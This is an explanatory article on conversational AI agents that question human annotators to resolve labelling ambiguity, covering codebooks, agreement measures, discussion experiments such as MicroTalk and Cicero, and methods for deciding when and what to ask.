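# Conversational AI agents that resolve ambiguity with human annotators

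## What is an annotation agent, and what ambiguity does it deal with?

An annotation agent is an AI system that converses with annotators, the people who label data, or asks them questions to settle a label or a labelling rule. Some annotators are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, and others are experts in the subject of the data. Current agents run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large bodies of text to produce their own text, which lets them hold a conversation. The agents deal with cases that the annotators' written instructions leave open.

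Annotation means adding information to raw data for some further use. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the subject and interviewed ten members of annotation teams. They count three kinds of task as annotation: labelling (which species is this plant?), evaluation (which of these two chatbot replies is better?) and production (write a caption for this video). AI developers use one set of labelled examples to train a model and a separate set to measure how often its answers are right. Social scientists and literary scholars also annotate, usually to count something in a large collection of texts.

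### Codebooks, gold labels and votes

In one annotation task, an annotator reads that "Litvinenko died of radioactive poisoning ... in his home in London" and has to decide whether this sentence expresses the claim that Litvinenko "lived in" London. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) describes giving this task to crowdworkers, whom an agent then questioned about their answers. Labels of this kind help to train programs that turn news text into database entries, such as a person's city of residence.

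Annotators follow a codebook, the written definitions and rules for assigning labels. A codebook for scoring quality is often called a rubric. The codebook for "lived in" can be short. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) told workers that "lived in" means staying in a place for longer than a visit, that working somewhere is not enough, and that anyone who has held national office may count as having lived in that country. Workers were to accept only what they could infer from the sentence, even if they knew other facts. An annotator who remembers from the news that Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, had settled in London must ignore that.

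Other codebooks are much longer. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 29 labels for what tutors do in transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Each label has an explanation, examples, counterexamples, and borderline cases that do and don't qualify. Two experts spent six months refining the codebook in weekly rounds of labelling, comparing their labels and discussing disagreements.

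A gold label is the label that a project treats as correct when it measures accuracy. Experts usually set gold labels, and only for part of the data. In the tutoring project, the two experts labelled each utterance separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. Drapeau and colleagues also used questions with known answers as an entrance test, and dropped workers who failed. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that even carefully built gold sets may contain errors. For 6.1% of the tutoring utterances, the experts agreed on more than one label, and the accuracy figures count only the one they recorded first.

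Most items never get a gold label, since a project that had one for every item would not need annotators. The usual substitute is to collect several labels per item and keep the majority's choice. This works when annotators are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. If three annotators each get 70% of yes-or-no items right, their majority gets about 78% right. If each gets only 40% right, the majority does worse than any of them, at about 35%. Hard items can come close to that bad case. On the "lived in" sentences that Drapeau and colleagues chose, a simple majority vote was right 58% of the time, when a coin would manage 50%. A more elaborate method, which estimates each worker's reliability from the pattern of votes, reached 64%. (Some projects do not merge votes at all and keep their spread as a "soft label".)

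### Four reasons to disagree about one sentence

Suppose two annotators split over Litvinenko, one answering yes and the other no. At least four things could have happened.

One of the annotators may have made a slip, which a second look is enough to correct. The same task also includes claims that someone "died in" a place, so a tired annotator might see "died" and "London" and answer the wrong question. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees mostly blamed such errors on fatigue, or on shortcuts such as scanning for keywords.

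The annotators may instead have hit a codebook gap, where the item is clear but the rules do not say how to label it. Both accept that Litvinenko had a home in London, but the short codebook does not say whether having a home somewhere amounts to "more than a visit". The official guidelines for the same relation do cover homes. They appear in Ellis (2014), *TAC KBP 2014 Slot Descriptions*, written at the Linguistic Data Consortium for a series of language-technology evaluations. Ellis asks for support in the wording of the text, gives "home", "house", "resides" and "grew up" as examples, and sets no minimum length of stay. A man who "returned to his house in Cilandak, Indonesia" counts as a resident of Indonesia. By those rules, the Litvinenko sentence does express that he lived in London. Adding a rule about homes to the short codebook would also settle every other sentence that mentions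 one. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an even plainer example, which is whether "Berlin" in "Berlin decided ..." is a location or an organization. Everyone understands the sentence, but annotators will still disagree on the label until a rule covers city names that stand for governments.

Item ambiguity arises when the item itself supports more than one reading. "His home in London" could be the house where Litvinenko lived all year or a flat that he used for a few weeks each summer. No rule can recover which one the writer meant, but a rule can make the difference irrelevant. Ellis counts a holiday home as a residence if the person clearly owns it, but not if it is a rental. A main home and an owned second home therefore get the same label, and the ambiguity remains only because the flat might have been rented. Whether an item is ambiguous also depends on the question. "In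 his home" could describe where he died or where he was poisoned, which makes no difference to "lived in" but could matter a good deal for "died in".

This also sets annotation apart from the better-known use of clarifying questions in chatbots and search engines. *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks who played the Weasley brother in Harry Potter, and a system that asks which brother. The user knows which brother they meant. An annotator usually did not write the text, so a question can reveal how the annotator reads it without revealing what the author meant.

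The last possibility is that the annotators differ in values or outlook. Both may understand the sentence and know the rules, yet a strict reader holds that it reports a death and mentions a home without stating that anyone lived anywhere, while a more liberal reader replies that people live in their homes. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which annotators divided according to how conservatively they interpreted a category's definition. In the Litvinenko case, the project could still write a rule about how much inference to allow, so a difference in outlook is hard to separate from a gap in the codebook. The distinction is clearer when the label depends on what people find offensive, because a new rule can impose one side's answer but the annotators will still see the matter differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites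 a study of offensive language by Sandri and colleagues (2023) in which subjectivity was the main source of disagreement.

Writers on annotation use different terms for these problems. Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" for the codebook gap described above, and "impossibility" for data that hold too little information to determine the label. They also add the annotator's identity as a source of uncertainty, which matters for AI systems. For example, if a project is meant to measure which of two replies people prefer, a model's label is the wrong kind of evidence, even if it looks sensible.

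How common each cause is depends on the task. Schaekermann and colleagues asked crowdworkers why they expected others to disagree with them. In the "lived in" and "died in" task, 49% cited missing context, even though the instructions had told them not to fill in missing information. In a task about spotting sarcasm in product reviews, only 4% did. Some differing answers don't reflect real disagreement. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, annotators reviewed and sorted their differing answers. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that could both be true, the figure was at least 72% for every question, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective.

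The right remedy for disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes random disagreement, caused by lapses of attention, from systematic disagreement, which has stable causes such as an unclear codebook. Collecting more votes reduces the effect of random errors, but it doesn't help when most annotators fill a gap in the instructions in the same wrong way. Clearer instructions would help in that case, as *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for a related language task. Misdiagnosing the cause can also hurt workers. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although agreement that low was more likely due to a fault in the instructions or the data.

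### Measuring agreement

Projects usually judge their labels by agreement, the share of items on which annotators give the same label. The raw share flatters them, because two people who answered at random would still match on many items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two annotators, A and B, label 100 sentences for "lived in" as follows.

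| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: yes | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| A: no | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Two annotators agree on 80 of 100 items, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each says yes to 60% of the items. If their answers were independent, both would say yes on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the items and both would say no on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which makes chance agreement 0.52. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, which means their agreement is a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

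In real projects, percent agreement can be much higher than kappa. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people judged whether a chatbot had completed what its user wanted. They agreed on 62% of labels, but kappa was only 0.25, which implies about 49% agreement by chance. Most of their disagreements were about conversations with no concrete task, such as one where the user types "Hi" and gets a greeting back. One annotator labeled these completed and the other did not, so the codebook seems not to have covered them clearly. Rare labels can also create a gap between agreement and kappa. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) compared a model's labels with those of three human raters. The model matched each rater on 94.2% to 95.4% of decisions, but pairwise kappa was only 0.71 to 0.76. The human majority had applied a label in just 23 of 240 decisions, and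 when labels are that rare, raters agree on most decisions by chance.

There is no settled threshold for a good kappa, and a high one would not show that the labels are right. Two annotators who both believe that a text must contain the words "lived in" or "resides in" will reject the Litvinenko sentence and every sentence like it. Their kappa will be 1, but they will be wrong each time under the official guidelines. Harvey and colleagues point out more generally that annotators can agree while misreading the concept in the same way. An agent that talks to every annotator makes this problem more pressing, because if it nudges them all in one direction, agreement goes up whether or not that direction is correct.

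### Who is asked, and about what

Researchers have brought AI systems into annotation in three arrangements, and evidence from one does not carry over automatically to another.

Some agents, such as the one Khadar and colleagues built, question annotators about their own labels. After an annotator labels the Litvinenko item, for example, the agent asks which words in the sentence support the label. They discuss it, and the annotator keeps or changes the label. This kind of agent works with one annotator on one item at a time, so it can catch a mistake or help the annotator notice a second reading. If the ambiguity comes from a gap in the codebook, the agent has to repeat the conversation with the next annotator, and it may end differently.

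He and colleagues tested a setup in which the agent asks an expert about a rule, and models then do the labelling. Several models apply an early codebook, an LLM drafts questions about where they disagree, and experts answer without seeing the cases behind the questions. For "lived in", a question might be whether mentioning someone's home in a city is enough. The answer goes into the codebook and determines the label of every sentence of that kind. This saves a great deal of expert time, but a bad answer affects all of those sentences.

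The remaining arrangement involves no conversation, so the system is not strictly an annotation agent. A model proposes a label next to the item, and the annotator accepts or overrides it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compares unaided labels for 200 quotes, from five annotators per quote, with labels from annotators who saw a model's suggestion in one of three formats. The most forceful format highlighted the suggested label in colour. Because the unaided labels show what people would have chosen on their own, such experiments provide much of the evidence on deference, the habit of adopting a system's answer because the system gave it. The annotators in these experiments could not argue with the model or hear its reasons, and a conversation could make deference weaker or stronger than a coloured highlight does.

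## Which disagreements can discussion settle?

Before language models could hold a conversation, researchers had annotators discuss labels with one another. Annotation agents that ask questions later took over the human partner's role, so the older experiments are a good guide to what discussing a label can achieve. Discussion corrected many labels when an item had a definite right answer. It worked less well when annotators found the definition vague or saw the case as a matter of taste.

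### From one counter-argument to a conversation

Drapeau and colleagues designed MicroTalk so that annotators could exchange arguments without being online at the same time. A worker first labels a sentence. If nobody has yet defended that label, the worker writes a short justification. If an earlier worker has defended the opposite label, MicroTalk displays that argument, and the current worker can keep or change their own label but cannot reply.

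In a test of these steps, 51 workers who only answered the questions got 59% right, while 116 workers who also justified and reconsidered their answers got 71%. The second group's answers were already 66% right before reconsideration, so more than half of the gain did not come from counter-arguments. Having to give reasons may have made people more careful, though Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that careless workers had quit the longer task.

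Counter-arguments can also do harm. In an early prototype, bad arguments persuaded almost as many workers to abandon a right answer as good arguments persuaded to abandon a wrong one. The researchers then wrote some of the counter-arguments themselves. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading these, compared with 20% after reading other workers' arguments, but about the same share of the changes led to the right answer. This is a concern for agents built on language models, which can write a polished argument for either answer.

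To address this, Drapeau and colleagues kept only workers whose justifications scored as complex on a readability formula. Those workers reached 78% accuracy. With this filter and a statistical method for combining answers, the full workflow reached 84%, compared with 64% for the same method without any argument. However, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) saw little effect from the readability filter in pilot experiments for *Cicero*. Also, the correct answer to all 20 of MicroTalk's test sentences was "yes", so anything that made workers more likely to say yes would also have raised accuracy.

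Cicero, Chen and colleagues' system, replaces the single counter-argument with a live chat. Workers first pass a quiz on the codebook, which has five short rules with names that are easy to cite. They then label every item alone and write down their reasons. Cicero pairs two workers who gave different answers, shows them both sets of reasons, and lets them argue until either one ends the chat, whether they have agreed or given up. It may later pair a worker with someone else who disagrees, but it never matches the same two people on the same question twice.

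On 23 "lived in" sentences, 20 of them from MicroTalk, average individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among the 38 workers who chatted and by 6.8 points among 12 who used a rebuilt version of MicroTalk. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts to see why people changed their answers. In 79% of cases an argument had convinced them, in 18% they had learned something about the rules, and in 3% the pair had settled what a term in the question meant.

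The other task came from the word game Codenames. Workers had to pick the one word on a list that was related to a "positive" clue and to none of the "negative" clues. In a training example, the candidates are "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues are "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues are "corporation" and "speed". The answer is "card", because a business is like a corporation and a knot is a unit of speed. Discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. This task is close to an ideal case for discussion, because the researchers had checked beforehand that each question had one best answer, and a worker who forgets that a knot is a unit of speed will probably change their answer once someone mentions it. The experiment had only 12 workers and seven main questions, and no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without discussion.

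A Cicero discussion took 225 seconds of worker time on average and paid 50 cents, while reading and answering a single counter-argument took 14 seconds and paid five cents. Workers spent much of the discussion time waiting for their partner to respond, which an agent would largely avoid. Discussion did not clearly improve later work. On new "lived in" questions that workers answered alone, those who had chatted got 73.9% right, those who had read counter-arguments 69.3%, and those who had done neither 66.7%, but these differences were not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues recommend saving discussion for difficult tasks where accuracy matters most, such as building test sets. For ordinary training data, they think it may be cheaper to collect more labels and tolerate the errors.

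MicroTalk and Cicero leave the codebook unchanged. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) uses disagreement to find what the codebook fails to cover. Chang et al. argue that screening out workers who label poorly does not make up for incomplete guidelines. In Revolt, workers label items, explain the ones they disagree about, and sort those into finer categories. The project team then decides which categories belong under which label. For the label "lived in", workers might separate main homes, holiday homes and rented flats without having to agree on whether a holiday home counts.

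### What keeps people apart

Schaekermann and colleagues studied which disagreements people can resolve through discussion. They recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks, spotting sarcasm and judging "lived in" and "died in" sentences. The work had four stages, which started an hour apart. Workers first labelled ten texts alone and highlighted their evidence. The system then put them in groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of group chat, each worker privately chose either label or a third option, "irresolvable". In the last stage, they saw one another's decisions. A disagreement counted as resolved only if everyone in the group had chosen the same label.

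In about half of 136 three-person groups, everyone ended up with the label that two of them had started with, so at least that many groups resolved their disagreement. The published results do not give the share resolved for each task or cause. For causes, Schaekermann and colleagues instead report a regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of agreement (the chance that a group agrees divided by the chance that it does not).

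Groups were less likely to agree when members attributed the dispute to personal taste, a fuzzy definition, or contradictory evidence in the text. If everyone in a group cited personal taste, the odds of agreement were about 0.12 times what they would have been if nobody had. For each of the other two causes, the odds were about 0.23 times as high. A group that would otherwise have a 60% chance of agreeing would have about a 15% chance if all its members called the case subjective, and about a 26% chance if they all blamed the definition.

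The result for fuzzy definitions suggests that discussion is a poor way to deal with gaps in the codebook. Workers can notice that a rule is missing, but they have no authority to write it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because workers named the cause after their discussion, and a group may have called a case subjective because it had failed to agree. The type of task mattered less than one might expect, as disputes about sarcasm were no less likely to end in agreement than disputes about where someone lived.

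Schaekermann and colleagues could check accuracy on 25 sentences with gold labels. Workers were more accurate after discussing a sentence than before, while two comparison groups showed no detectable improvement. One group, with 24 people, looked at the items again. The other, with 26, also saw who had agreed or disagreed with them. So the benefit seems to come from exchanging reasons. However, the comparison groups were small, and answers changed to "irresolvable" were not scored. Workers had also been offered 50 cents for every dispute in which the whole group chose the correct answer, which gave them an incentive to agree as well as to be right.

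Groups whose members wrote similar amounts were less likely to agree, and when they did, their label was less likely to be correct. Perhaps discussion helped when one person had spotted something and explained it to the others. If quieter members had merely given in to a talkative one, there would be little reason for the agreed label to be correct more often.

Each stage took around 15 minutes, and a worker who finished all four earned $6. The whole process could take up to four hours, but workers could do other things between stages. Khadar and colleagues, who later used these data as a benchmark for their agent, describe this elapsed time as time spent on ten items. Coordination was a bigger problem, as about 22% of workers left before the end and the researchers had to exclude 110 of 418 groups, mostly because too few members or no dissenter remained.

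### When the annotators are experts

Experts may be better at reaching agreement, although that doesn't guarantee a better label. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three sleep technologists divide recordings of sleepers' body signals into stages of sleep. The technologists disagreed on 29% of the 1,920 half-minute segments. They then met in person to discuss 30 of the disputed segments, with no time limit, and could call a case irresolvable. All 30 discussions ended in unanimous agreement.

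The agreed labels matched the earlier majority vote with a kappa of only 0.54, so the majority had not simply got its way. One technologist's original labels matched the agreed ones barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.02). Some causes of disagreement were easy to fix. For example, the technologists had set their screens to different scales, so the same signal looked different to each of them. Other segments contained more than one stage of sleep, and the experts had to decide which was dominant. For those, unanimity may only mean that the experts settled on a convention. The study has no gold label to show whether the new labels were better. According to one account the researchers cite, the true stage is unknown and experts' combined opinions can only approximate it.

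When there is no gold label, a useful check on discussion is to compare the resulting judgments with those of people who took no part in it. Two people who have just talked will tend to agree with each other, but if they have moved towards a better answer, they should also agree more with others who judged the same item. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) applied this check while building a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals in sets of three, with four researchers per set. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its differences before revising its scores. Baig and colleagues then measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair.

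The headline result is a rise from 53% to 68%. The lower figure covers all preferences before discussion, while the higher one covers only those that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Two things therefore changed at once. The full results separate them (the number of comparisons is in brackets):

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
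| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Across all preferences, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Counting only the preferences held with strong confidence would have raised it from 53% to 59% without any discussion. Discussion might account for the other nine points, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in samples this small. The two strong-confidence groups also contain different preferences, because researchers could revise their confidence along with their scores. If discussion made them less confident in their shakier judgements, agreement among the rest would rise even if nobody changed their mind about a proposal. That would still be useful, because it would mean discussion helps people recognize which of their labels to trust.

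Baig and colleagues argue that discussion added something, since averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement. But one researcher supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence preferences after discussion, so the result is weak evidence about researchers in general.

The recorded conversations help explain why talking had so little effect overall. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. A partner can quickly correct either problem. But a short conversation is unlikely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, or the 21% that came from different views on how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count.

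### Should a project settle them at all?

Resolving a disagreement about "lived in" is usually a good outcome, because the project has defined the relation and the database needs an entry. A label that departs from the definition is a mistake, even if the annotator sincerely believes it. Having a single label per item also makes a model's accuracy simple to state.

Perspectivists object to extending this approach to every task. They hold that an item can have several correct labels and that a dataset should keep annotators' differing labels. Khadar and colleagues share this view and trace it to Aroyo and Welty (2015), Plank (2022) and Cabitza and colleagues (2023), among others. Their main argument is that merging votes removes minority views and passes the resulting bias on to models trained on the data. They point to content moderation models that have disproportionately affected minority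 groups because the training data lacked diversity and social context.

The two sides disagree more about what a label measures than about discussion. If a label records whether an item meets a definition, whoever wrote the definition can rule on hard cases, but no ruling can make a reaction wrong when the label records how people react to a joke or an insult. Perspectivists therefore have no reason to avoid discussion as long as nobody has to agree at the end. Schaekermann and colleagues included the "irresolvable" option partly to reduce the pressure for consensus.

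The choice affects what a model learns. All the sarcasm reviews in Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment came from an older dataset, where five annotators had split 3 to 2 on each one. If three annotators called a review sarcastic and two did not, a majority label records only "sarcastic", while a soft label records 0.6 for "sarcastic" and 0.4 for "not sarcastic".

In training, a model estimates the probability *p* that the review is sarcastic and receives a penalty that depends on the target *q*:

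penalty = −[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

With the majority label, *q* is 1. With the soft label, it is 0.6.

| Model's estimate that the review is sarcastic | Penalty with majority label | Penalty with soft label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

The majority label pushes the model towards certainty about a review that readers disagreed on. With the soft label, the penalty is lowest when the model estimates 0.6, which matches the split.

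The majority label is also unreliable. If 60% of all potential annotators find the review sarcastic, a new panel of five will vote that it isn't about 32% of the time. The soft label has a similar weakness, because five votes are too few to measure a split well. Panels drawn from the same population will often divide 4 to 1 or 2 to 3.

A soft label also preserves mistakes. Imagine the same 3 to 2 split over whether Litvinenko lived in London, where both dissenters had confused "lived in" with "died in". A soft label would then teach the model that the sentence is doubtful, although the official guidelines settle it. Discussion before the votes are counted could remove that error. The two dissenters would correct themselves, the vote would become 5 to 0, and the majority and soft labels would coincide. If the five annotators discussed the sarcastic review instead, the split might well remain,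 and it would be better evidence of a real difference in how people read it. The danger is that people may give way just to be agreeable, which also produces 5 to 0. (Suggestions from an AI system can shift the split too.)

### Telling a codebook gap from a difference in values

Chen and Zhang (2023) propose a workflow that partly sorts disagreements by cause. Their annotation tool measures ambiguity and disagreement separately for each item. Ambiguous items get more context, while disputed items go to a discussion that produces new guidelines. But a gap in the codebook and a difference in values can both show up as disagreement, and new guidelines fully resolve only the gap.

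The experiments above suggest a way to tell these disagreements apart, though none of them tested it. The agent could first ask each annotator separately to reread the item and say in their own words what it means. Someone who made a slip will often notice it then. If the annotators describe the item differently, the item itself is ambiguous, and more context may help.

If annotators describe a case in the same way but still choose different labels, one test is to write two opposite rules that would each settle it and ask every annotator whether they could accept either one. For "Berlin decided ...", one rule would make "Berlin" a location and the other an organization. Most annotators would presumably accept either rule, as long as everyone used the same one. That points to a gap in the codebook, which the project can fill by choosing one of the rules.

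Some annotators may find a comment insulting while others find it harmless. If a rule labels such comments "not offensive", the first group could apply the label correctly and still think it false. When annotators reject a rule for this kind of reason, they probably disagree about values. Testing whether they can follow the rule would hide that disagreement, because paid annotators can apply almost any rule, even one they reject.

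Annotators may object to a rule because of their values or for other reasons, and how the project team should respond depends on the reason. For example, an annotator might object that never counting a holiday home as a residence would leave gaps in the database. This objection is about the purpose of the labels, so the team can answer it. If the annotator instead says that a comment is an insult whatever the codebook calls it, the team has to decide whose reaction it wants to measure, or keep both labels.

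## How does an agent decide when to ask and what to ask?

Working out why annotators disagree can take several questions per item, and few projects can ask that many about every item. An agent therefore has to find the doubtful cases, judge whether a question is worth someone's time, choose and word it, and know when to stop. Most methods for these steps come from research on chatbots and search tools, where the person who answers the question also made the original request. The results below come from such related tasks unless the study concerns annotation.

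### Finding the doubtful cases

An agent can look for items on which several models disagree. The models label the same items from the same codebook, and the agent measures how widely their labels are spread. He and colleagues did this for their tutoring codebook with normalised vote entropy:

D(u) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂ *n*

For an item u, *p* is the share of models that chose a particular label, the sum covers every label that got a vote, and *n* is the number of models. If six models split 5 to 1, the numerator is 0.65 and the denominator, log₂ 6, is 2.58, so D(u) is 0.25.

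| Votes of six models | D(u) |
| --- | --- |
| 6–0 | 0 |
| 5–1 | 0.25 |
| 3–3 | 0.39 |
| 3–2–1 | 0.56 |
| Six different labels | 1 |

With six models, a yes-or-no task such as "lived in" can never score above 0.39, because an item gets the top score only when every model picks a different label. If a project asked only about items scoring above 0.5, it could ask about tutoring utterances, which have 30 possible labels, but never about a "lived in" sentence.

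A high score suggests that an item is hard to label but does not show why. He and colleagues checked this with three models on 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less often their majority label was right.

A low score is less informative, because models can all make the same mistake, just as annotators can. If all six models wrongly reject the Litvinenko sentence, D(u) is 0 and the agent has no reason to ask about it.

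Using models from different companies makes this less likely. He and colleagues found that labels varied much more between companies than between models from the same company. Telling a model to imitate a particular expert, with that expert's dissertation as a guide, produced little variation. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so people still need to check some of the items on which all the models agree.

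*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) shows that measuring a single model's uncertainty, for example by asking it the same thing several times, takes less compute but works poorly for ambiguity. The study has 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that needs clarification because it lacks a key detail. It tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models. On the clear questions, the best measure scored 0.64 at picking out wrong answers, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. When the ambiguous versions were included, no measure scored above 0.45.

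The models tended to settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and stick to it, which made them look more certain than when they were simply wrong. Similarly, a model that always takes "his home in London" to mean a main home will say "yes" every time, and its answers won't show that there is a second reading. But when a question had several good answers, the models' answers varied, which made right answers look doubtful.

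A single model may do better if it first lists the possible readings of a question and estimates how likely each is. Wen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *CLEAR-KGQA*, a system that answers questions from a database. For "What was Alice Walker famous for?", it finds two people with that name, a British fencer and an American author. It estimates the probability of each from how well known she is and how well her description fits the question, then computes the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the choice is. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the model gets a hint that it may need to ask. On a set of real search questions, accuracy rose from 71 to 83 out of 100. However, a second model played the user and could see the correct database query, so its replies were more dependable than a person's might be.

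Where to set such a threshold depends on which error does more harm. Murzaku, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid needless questions in *ECLAIR*, a system for an Adobe business assistant. On 100 difficult user queries, 90% of the queries it flagged did need clarification, up from 73% with an earlier method, but it caught only 64% of the queries that needed it, down from 83%. That trade-off may suit a chatbot whose users can correct a bad answer at once. In annotation, an ambiguity the agent misses can spoil many labels before anyone notices, so a project may accept more needless questions.

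### Choosing an informative question

Once a case looks doubtful, the agent can draft several questions and estimate how much each would reduce its uncertainty. Suppose the codebook defines "lived in" only as staying longer than a visit, and the agent identifies four ways to read this. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Reading of the rule | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Only a main home counts; the text need not say how long the person stayed | 0.4 |
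| Any home counts; the text need not say how long the person stayed | 0.3 |
| Any home counts, but the text must say how long the person stayed | 0.2 |
| Only a main home counts, and the text must say how long the person stayed | 0.1 |

The expected information gain of a question is the agent's present uncertainty minus the uncertainty it expects to have left after the answer:

EIG(q) = H(now) − Σ *p*(a) H(after answer a)

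H is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For these four readings, H is 1.85 bits. The sum covers every possible answer a.

"Does a second home count?" separates the readings with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 from those with 0.3 and 0.2. The two answers are equally likely, so the question gives 1 bit, the most that any yes-or-no question can. "Must the text say how long the person stayed?" splits the readings 0.7 to 0.3 and gives 0.88 bits. A question that isolates the least likely reading gives 0.47 bits, because the answer will probably be no and three readings will remain.

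Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a procedure in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*. The model generates sample solutions that fit the request, drafts some questions, and works out how each question would divide the solutions. It then asks the question with the largest gain after subtracting a penalty. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat all the solutions as equally likely, because the model's probability estimates may not match the person's. This makes the best yes-or-no question the one that splits the solutions in half. In a guessing game and in programming tasks, this procedure worked better than having the model generate a good question directly.

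The method has two weaknesses for annotation. It can't ask about a reading that the model didn't generate, and it assumes that the person always knows the right answer. An annotator who didn't write the codebook may have to say "I don't know".

### Is the answer worth the time?

The most informative question can still be useless. Suppose 200 sentences mention someone's main home without saying how long they stayed there. Under the two most likely readings, all 200 should be labeled "yes", so the agent would guess "yes" if it had to. There is a 30% chance that this guess is wrong. If each label takes a minute to redo, the expected loss is 0.3 × 200 = 60 minutes.

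An expert could answer the question about length of stay in five minutes, which would settle all 200 labels and save 55 minutes on average. "Does a second home count?" would yield more information but save no time, because "yes" would still be the agent's best guess for these sentences after either answer. That guess would have a 20% chance of being wrong after one answer and 40% after the other, which averages 30%, the same as before asking.

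A question is more worthwhile when its answer affects more labels. If there is a 30% risk of having to relabel and each label takes a minute to redo, a five-minute question must affect about 17 labels to save as much time as it takes. For a single sentence, it would save an average of 18 seconds. So longer questions make more sense when they concern a rule, while a question about one item needs to be very quick, unless that item is unusually important (in a small test set, for example).

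This calculation counts every minute equally, but an expert's minute may cost several times as much as a crowdworker's. It also holds only if someone would notice the bad labels and redo them. If nobody did, the loss would be whatever harm those labels caused later, which is much harder to express in minutes.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *Value of Information*. Their agent estimates how good its decision would be now and how good it would be after each possible answer to a question. The difference is the question's value. The agent subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, then asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question's value exceeds the penalty. In their experiments, a correct animal guess earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, so more questions are worth asking for the diagnosis.

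Dong and colleagues compared this rule with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's confidence reached a threshold. Across four tasks and a range of penalties for each question, the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Someone still has to set the penalty, and the probabilities come from the model, which simulates how the person might reply. If the model misses an interpretation or gives one too much probability, it will undervalue the question that would have exposed the problem.

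Tanjim and colleagues describe alternatives to asking. Some systems silently rewrite an unclear request, which is risky because the user may never find out, and others answer every plausible reading. An annotation agent could similarly record a provisional label for each reading and wait to ask until enough items depend on the same question.

### Wording the question

The same doubt can lead to quite different questions:

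| Form | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Open question | How should we label sentences that mention someone's home? |
| Yes or no | Is having a home in a city enough for "lived in"? |
| Choice between readings | Which homes count: only a main home, any home the person owns, or any home at all? |
| Hypothetical variant | Would your label change if the sentence said "his holiday flat in London"? |

An open question can bring out a reading that the agent had not considered, but it takes more effort to answer, and the agent may misinterpret the free-text reply. If the question is too vague, the annotator may not know what the problem is. Murzaku and colleagues give the example of a user who types only "ABC". A typical assistant might ask what the user means, while ECLAIR first looks up the name and then asks whether the user means the dataset or the segment. The user can reply by clicking a button.

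Asking an annotator to choose among four equally likely readings yields two bits of information, twice as much as the best yes-or-no question. But the annotator has to read and compare every option, and if their view isn't listed, they may pick the closest one. Adding a "none of these" option makes that less likely.

Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer and work well when the options are already narrow. *Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP* (Honnibal, 2026), published by the annotation software company Explosion, describes a workflow that relies on them. Three to five models find names in text and label each one as, for example, a person or an organization. A statistical method then estimates how reliable each model is and how probable each label is. People answer yes-or-no questions about uncertain cases, the method updates its estimates, and people review whatever is still in doubt.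 Human annotation took 10 to 20 minutes on each of two small datasets. Such answers correct individual labels, but a "no" to "Is 'Berlin' a location here?" does not show what rule the annotator has in mind.

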